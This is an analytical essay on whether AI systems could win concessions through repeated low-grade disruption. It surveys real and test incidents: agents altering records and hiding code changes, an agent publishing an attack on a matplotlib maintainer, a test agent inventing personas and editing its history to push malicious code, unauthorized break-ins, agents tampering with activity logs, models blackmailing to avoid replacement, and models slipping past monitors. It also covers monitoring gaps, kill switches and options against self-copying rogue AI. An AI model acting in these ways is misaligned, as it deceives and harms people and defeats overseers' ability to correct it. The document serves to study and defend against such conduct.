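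Anthropic's follow-up also found new kinds of misconduct in simulated workplaces. Agents altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. The agents got around people without pressuring them. This is a problem for anyone relying on AI systems to be honest, but it is only weak evidence that they would turn to extortion.

### An attack on a volunteer programmer

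The best-known case of an AI agent trying to hurt someone who had refused it something began in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, free software that many scientists use to draw charts. Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The project had reserved that task for human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

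The agent responded by publishing an attack on Shambaugh and linking to it in the discussion of its request. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The agent also accused him of gatekeeping and insisted that nothing was wrong with its code. Its demand was fairly clear, even though it never offered to take the post down if he changed his decision.

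Matplotlib's maintainers kept the agent's pull request closed despite the pressure, and later decided that the speed improvement was not worth having anyway. Matt mentions in *Misaligned PRs* that the agent apologized, so the pressure did not last long. One angry post was unlikely to wear down a project with several maintainers and a great deal of public sympathy. A lone volunteer might have responded differently if searches for their name had turned up a new attack every week.

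Shambaugh then suffered another harm, apparently unintended, when the news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to him several sentences he had never written. Shambaugh guessed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the reporters had asked a chatbot to collect quotations from his blog, which blocks AI systems, and that the chatbot had made some up. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and withdrew the article.

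The person running the agent came forward anonymously. In a later post by Shambaugh, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied telling it to attack Shambaugh, but had given it written personality instructions that encouraged it to stand its ground. The operator had also switched it between models from different companies, so that no single company could see everything it was doing. After the attack, the operator left it running for six days and did not explain why.

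It is hard to know how much of this to believe. 404 Media points out that Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, contained many posts by humans posing as interesting AI systems. If the operator's account is true, the agent chose a harmful method by itself, and a person who could have stopped it let it continue. If not, this was ordinary harassment by a person using an AI agent as cover.

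### Pressure on a maintainer during a British test

An AI agent put more sustained pressure on another maintainer a few months later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise.

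The agent needed a maintainer's approval, so it invented several people and used them to press for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another name, but the maintainer still refused.

The agent in this campaign pressed a demand persistently, but it relied on deception and did not offer to stop hurting the maintainer in exchange for approval. The campaign therefore resembled the fake grassroots campaign in Christiano's essay more than extortion. It failed because a person looked carefully at the code.

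Such behaviour was common for Mythos 5 under these conditions. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found that agents overstepped its limits in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, or about 21%. The other six models accounted for one case in 79 runs.

As in the blackmail experiments, some agents had reason to think that no permitted action would work. AISI had set up the task wrongly in a number of runs, which led agents to believe that they couldn't complete it without exceeding their instructions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also exceeded their instructions in some runs where they had everything they needed to complete it.

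One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise. Later agents found these messages and reused the first agent's accounts. Copies of a hospital scheduler might similarly continue a campaign that an earlier copy started, even if the vendor had shut that copy down.

The agent called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by resuming the task in a simulation from just before the attack. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the agent's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When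 the notes also included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

Suspicion of a test can therefore make a model behave better or worse. It made Claude Opus 4 less likely to blackmail Kyle, but Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets on the grounds that they were simulated, often with very poor evidence that they were. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence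 even when the model writes that nothing around it is real.

Other test agents have broken into real systems without making demands. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, reports that AISI's disclosure followed several others, including one about OpenAI test agents that did harm when they breached the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet.

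In Schelling's terms, these agents took what they wanted instead of making someone give it to them. An agent that can get into a system directly doesn't need leverage over the system's owner. AISI's agent turned to the maintainer only because its plan required a human's approval. If this pattern holds, AI systems would be most likely to pressure people where technical barriers are strong and a person can let them through.

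### A ransom demand from an AI agent

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report from the security company Sysdig, describes a ransomware attack in which an AI agent broke into a victim's systems, made the data unusable and wrote the ransom demand. Sysdig called it the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish.

A human had still chosen the target. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks a person was directing the agent, and not very skilfully. Nobody had stored the decryption keys, so the victim could not have recovered its data even by paying, and there was no bitcoin address for collecting a ransom.

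The attack therefore involved harm and a demand, but paying could not bring relief. By contrast, all but three of the 119 Dutch victims who paid received a key. If agents often destroy data that they claim to be holding for ransom, victims will hear about it and have even less reason to pay.

But cheap attacks can be profitable even if very few victims pay. If AI agents cut the cost of an attack from the $5,000 in the earlier example to $50, attackers would break even with only one victim in 2,000 paying, instead of one in 20. Criminals could then keep attacking small organizations that almost never pay, and most of the damage would benefit no one.

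JadePuffer shows what criminals can do with AI agents, but it provides little evidence about what AI systems would do for themselves. The money would have gone to a person, and the agent had no apparent stake in whether the victim paid. Police could in principle have ended the campaign by arresting the agent's operator.

### Machine-written nuisance

AI systems have caused far more repeated, bearable harm by accident than by design. Open-source projects depend on maintainers who read every code change and bug report strangers send, and AI has made both very easy to produce. PC Gamer describes a "tidal wave" of machine-written code at matplotlib. People copied some of it from AI tools, and agents submitted some on their own. The Linux kernel's documentation has had similar trouble.

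The maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, paid rewards for finding security bugs and faced a flood of bad reports. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg said that more than 15% of reports used to describe a real problem, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. That means the maintainers went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real problem to reading more than 20. Many of the bad reports were fluent and detailed, so dismissing them took time.

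Stenberg responded by ending the rewards at the end of January 2026. People could still report bugs, but they no longer had a chance of earning money by submitting a chatbot's guess. A payment ban works by the same logic, but curl controlled all the money, so it didn't have to worry about anyone else paying.

Other projects restricted access. Matplotlib kept some simple tasks for humans, and tldraw, which makes drawing software, began automatically closing code contributions from outsiders in January 2026. The following month GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, added a setting that lets them turn off such contributions altogether.

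All of these accommodations left whoever was sending the material with less than before. When people can choose how to accommodate a nuisance, they may well shut it out. The hospital example may mislead on this point, because the only accommodation that stops the outages there is the one the AI system is trying to get.

The restrictions also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Honest researchers lost their rewards from curl, and newcomers found it harder to contribute to tldraw. So repeated disruption can do people a good deal of harm even when nobody gains leverage from it.

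Maintainers can probably refuse more easily than hospital managers, because a project can reject a stranger's code and carry on as before. Quieter concessions are also likely to be missing from the public record, since a project announces that it is ending its rewards, but a tired maintainer doesn't announce that they approved a doubtful change.

### Whose aims the harm served

| Case | Harm | Demand | Promise to stop | Persistence | Concession |
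|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail experiments | Threatened, in a simulation | Cancel the replacement | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Matplotlib | Public attack | Implied: accept the code | No | Brief | None |
| AISI's test | Deception, attempted attack | Approve the code | No | Several days | None |
| JadePuffer | Lost data | Ransom | Worthless | None reported | None reported |
| Hugging Face | Break-in | None | No | None reported | None |
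| Machine-written submissions | Wasted time | Accept the code or pay a reward | No | Yes | Mostly tighter rules |

Many unconnected people and agents with no common purpose caused the most persistent harm, so nobody could promise that it would stop. Models in a simulation made the clearest promise, but their threat could work only once.

People supplied the goal in nearly all of these cases. A criminal wanted money from JadePuffer's victim, the matplotlib agent's operator wanted it to contribute to scientific software, and AISI wanted its agents to solve a puzzle. The matplotlib and AISI agents seem to have chosen the harmful methods themselves. AI systems came closest to having an aim of their own in the version of the blackmail experiment where models faced replacement without any conflict over goals. Some still did harm to prevent it.

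This is only partly reassuring, because an assigned goal could be enough to produce the hospital's outages. Suppose the vendor trains the scheduler to fill as many operating slots as possible, and the restrictions reduce how many it can fill. The scheduler would then have a reason to make the restrictions unpopular, even if it had no goal of surviving or gaining power. Its task also never ends, whereas AISI's agents would have had no further use for the maintainer after finishing theirs.

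### Disruption that nobody would recognize

Someone noticed each of these cases, usually because the harm was strange or public. The harm from implicit extortion might be neither, and its victims might report only unreliable software.

Companies have searched for AI misconduct on a very large scale, but for kinds other than low-grade disruption. After its first discoveries, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as serious as the four break-ins it had already identified. That is good evidence that such break-ins were rare in its tests. But the scan first looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that quietly did its assigned job badly.

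AISI discovered its own incident partly by luck. The misconduct started on 25 July 2026, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The institute found it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system.

Monitoring AI systems' actions may also be getting less effective. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated enclosure while another AI system checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest enclosure without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost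 every escape that required the most complicated steps.

The models in that experiment were following instructions, so it measured their ability to avoid notice, not their wish to. More worryingly, OpenAI has reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with records of their own activity. The agents were open about this in their written reasoning, and METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that they had managed to falsify that reasoning. An engineer investigating why the hospital's scheduler keeps failing would depend on the same kinds of records.

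## Whether people could remove the source of the disruption

A company usually can't reach the criminals who attacked it with ransomware, but the hospital knows where its scheduler is, and its staff or the vendor can switch it off. An AI system in that position has leverage only while people would lose more by removing it than by accommodating it. If copies are running where nobody can switch them off, removal may be far harder or may not work at all.

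### What removal costs when people control the servers

In the earlier examples, replacing the scheduler costs $900,000 and conceding costs $300,000 a year. Suppose the new scheduler itself costs $400,000, and that the hospital has to work on paper for 25 days while engineers install it, at $20,000 a day. Managers who care only about cost should remove the old scheduler when

*K* + *d* × *w* < *A* × *T*

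where *K* is the price of the replacement, *d* is the number of days without a scheduler, *w* is the cost of each of those days, *A* is the yearly cost of accommodation and *T* is how many years the managers expect the problem to last. At these figures, removal pays if the problem would last more than three years. If the hospital could get the new scheduler running in five days, removal would cost $500,000 and pay for itself in 20 months.

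This also limits how much the AI system can get. Managers who plan three years ahead would tolerate up to $300,000 a year in the first case, but only about $167,000 in the second. Preparing for a quick changeover therefore weakens the system's position even if the hospital never makes the change.

Developers can switch a model off for every customer at once, but they also have much more to lose. The investor research firm Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue. Its total revenue was therefore about $35 billion, or $97 million a day. The 40 hospitals in an earlier example lost $12 million a year between them, which is about three hours of such a developer's revenue. No developer would withdraw all its models over a loss of that size, but it might well withdraw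 one version or cut off one vendor's scheduler.

### How much people depend on AI services

AI developers use AI heavily. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. By August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work.

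These figures measure how much Anthropic uses Claude, not how badly it would cope without it. People were still leading the research in February, so they could presumably do so again, though more slowly. That may not be true for long. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers a drastic acceleration of progress imminent, and skills fade when nobody uses them. If engineers came to suspect Claude, they would also have to check a huge amount of code it had written, and they couldn't trust it to help.

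Other programmers are becoming more dependent too. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025.

Users sometimes have to manage without these services. *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage* (Schoon, 2026) describes a morning in September when several Claude services failed. But people can put off their work until a short outage ends, and they can't do that if the service is never coming back.

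### Whether one model can replace another

Some customers can change suppliers. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) lists the volatility of Anthropic's large customers among the risks to the company's stability, and according to Sacra the five largest account for about a quarter of its revenue. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had switched it between several companies' models. But Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. That growth suggests customers are becoming more dependent, though it also gives them more reason to keep a second supplier ready.

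A programmer can switch to another model and give it much the same written instructions. Replacing the hospital's scheduler would be harder, because engineers have connected it to patient records and staff rotas, and staff have built their routines around it. If the scheduler runs on a general-purpose model, the vendor might be able to change the model and leave those connections in place, which would be much cheaper than buying a new product.

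The replacement also has to behave better. A customer who switched between two of the models in Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments could easily have ended up with the same problem. Switching can make more difference among newer models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, though the other six models often did.

### Copies that nobody controls

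The second case is an AI system that has copied itself onto computers around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examines three options for a quick, unilateral US response if such a system threatened a catastrophe.

The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on. A single blast would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 of them. Even then, the computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field strength inside to about a tenth. The pulses could also cripple the power grid that people need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the blasts for the start of a war.

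Shutting down the internet would not require nuclear explosions. The government could try to make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that tell other networks where to send traffic, but most of those operators are probably outside the United States. It could also disable the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This looks more feasible, because nine of the 12 organizations that run them have their headquarters on American territory. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, as stored copies of the addresses expired, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. People could also physically disconnect the busiest exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

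Shutting down the internet would also leave every existing copy of the AI system in place. People would have to find and delete the copies without using the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies tried to work without it.

Vermeer's remaining option is to send other AI tools after the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer AI" would find its copies and delete them. Hunters could use whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. However, people might have to give the hunters so much independence that they lost control of them too. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative, and concludes that preventing such a crisis is the best protection.

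The paper deliberately leaves out both local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. People would be most likely to consider these measures against low-grade disruption. Nobody would set off nuclear weapons because an AI system kept forcing hospitals to cancel appointments, so its victims' most powerful weapons would do little to deter an AI system that understood this.

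### How officials responded in an exercise

People may not know what they are trying to remove. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which brings together the president's senior security advisers. The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible until a week later in the game, when the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

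The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to move quickly to prevent further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time.

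The report doesn't record any group proposing to negotiate with the AI. Players wanted to understand its motives and psychology so they could communicate with it, but all four groups tried to attack it. They had little to negotiate about, since the AI never communicated and its motives were unknown. The exercise is therefore poor evidence about how officials would treat an AI system that offered to stop in return for something modest. Killing 26 people is also far beyond low-grade disruption, and would make a bargain much harder to defend in public.

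Players in every run wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems without shutting down everything, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were vulnerable or what side effects the emergency measures would have. They identified some steps that made sense no matter who was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

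### Harm too small for drastic action

Governments have no agreed point at which they would act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France spent time debating whether criminals' use of a fictional AI model for cyberattacks was a national crisis or a routine problem.

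The model's developer had government funding, so officials could not act against it without admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. In the second half of the exercise, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download. The officials then lost even the leverage they had over the first developer. Such a model falls between the two cases because each copy runs on somebody's computer, but no single company can switch them all off.

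Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests that people should use a drastic measure only when the harm from the AI is roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre, the next level includes shutting down networks, and the most extreme includes cutting off power. Gruetzemacher expects the second level to be much more disruptive than the first.

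That jump creates a middle range, where harm is too frequent to ignore but too small to justify the only measures that would end it. One of the paper's scenarios would fit this range if its harm were mild enough. In it, a swarm of fairly simple agents copy themselves across cloud services and household devices. Disconnecting one data centre would leave most of them running, and disconnecting a country would do more damage than the agents do.

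The size of the range depends partly on whether removal lasts. Gruetzemacher describes an AI system that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that watches the news and restarts it when people relax. If *H* is the yearly harm, *t* is how many years it would otherwise continue, *p* is the chance that removal works for good and *G* is what removal costs, then removal is worth trying when

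*p* × *H* × *t* > *G*

Here are some invented figures for a swarm that would otherwise remain for five years:

| Measure | Cost | Chance of lasting success | Yearly harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National network shutdown | $50 billion | 50% | $20 billion |
| The same shutdown after hardening | $10 billion | 50% | $4 billion |
| Targeted removal | $1 billion | 50% | $400 million |
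| Targeted removal with better detection | $1 billion | 80% | $250 million |

If the swarm does $2 billion of harm a year, a government should act if it can use either form of targeted removal, but if its only option is a shutdown, it should leave the swarm alone, even after hardening.

The victims have even less power to end the harm. If 10,000 organizations share that $2 billion equally, each loses $200,000 a year, and none can order a shutdown. But each can make concessions. For example, an IT department might leave a copy running on a spare server because deleting the previous copy led to a week of attacks.

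### Making removal cheaper

People who doubt that this gives AI systems lasting leverage can reply that the middle range can change. Hardening makes each attack less harmful and a shutdown easier to survive. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would then be more willing to order one, which could deter AI systems that plan ahead. Better targeting helps more directly, and companies are already working on it.

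Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes several attempts to build systems that can stop AI agents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a switch that can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and then block the credentials the agent needs.

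A switch that stops one agent does much less harm than one that stops a whole service, but it works only on agents that depend on credentials the switch's owner can block. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed chips that refuse to run without a valid licence, which could stop copies running elsewhere. Axios notes that countries would have to coordinate to put this feature in all of the most advanced AI chips. Even then, small agents might still run on ordinary household devices.

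Restarting a system quickly is risky if it caused the disruption deliberately. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" that interrupt a system and let people restart it soon afterwards, like a halt in stock trading. If the system is hostile, people should keep it restricted until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. If the hospital mistook sabotage for an accident, it would restart the scheduler and the outages would resume.

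Detection is still unreliable. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes. Repetition would make those 12 easier to catch. An attack with a 30% chance of being detected each time has an 83% chance of being caught at least once in five attempts. Repetition would help much less against the 20 it always missed, which are the methods a system planning a long campaign would have reason to use.

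Several measurements would show whether the middle range is shrinking. One is how often monitors catch quiet sabotage that researchers have mixed in with ordinary faults, and how often they wrongly flag a system. Another is how long it takes to find the cause after the first outage. To estimate how often removal lasts, researchers could release harmless self-copying programs on a closed network, try to delete them all, and count how many were running again a month later.

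Hospitals could measure the effect of removing the scheduler by switching it off for a day, under safe conditions, and counting the operations they had to postpone. AI developers could run the same test on their coding agents. They would have to repeat it often, because a test at Anthropic in February, when Claude led none of the research, would have been a poor guide to the effect of removing Claude in August.
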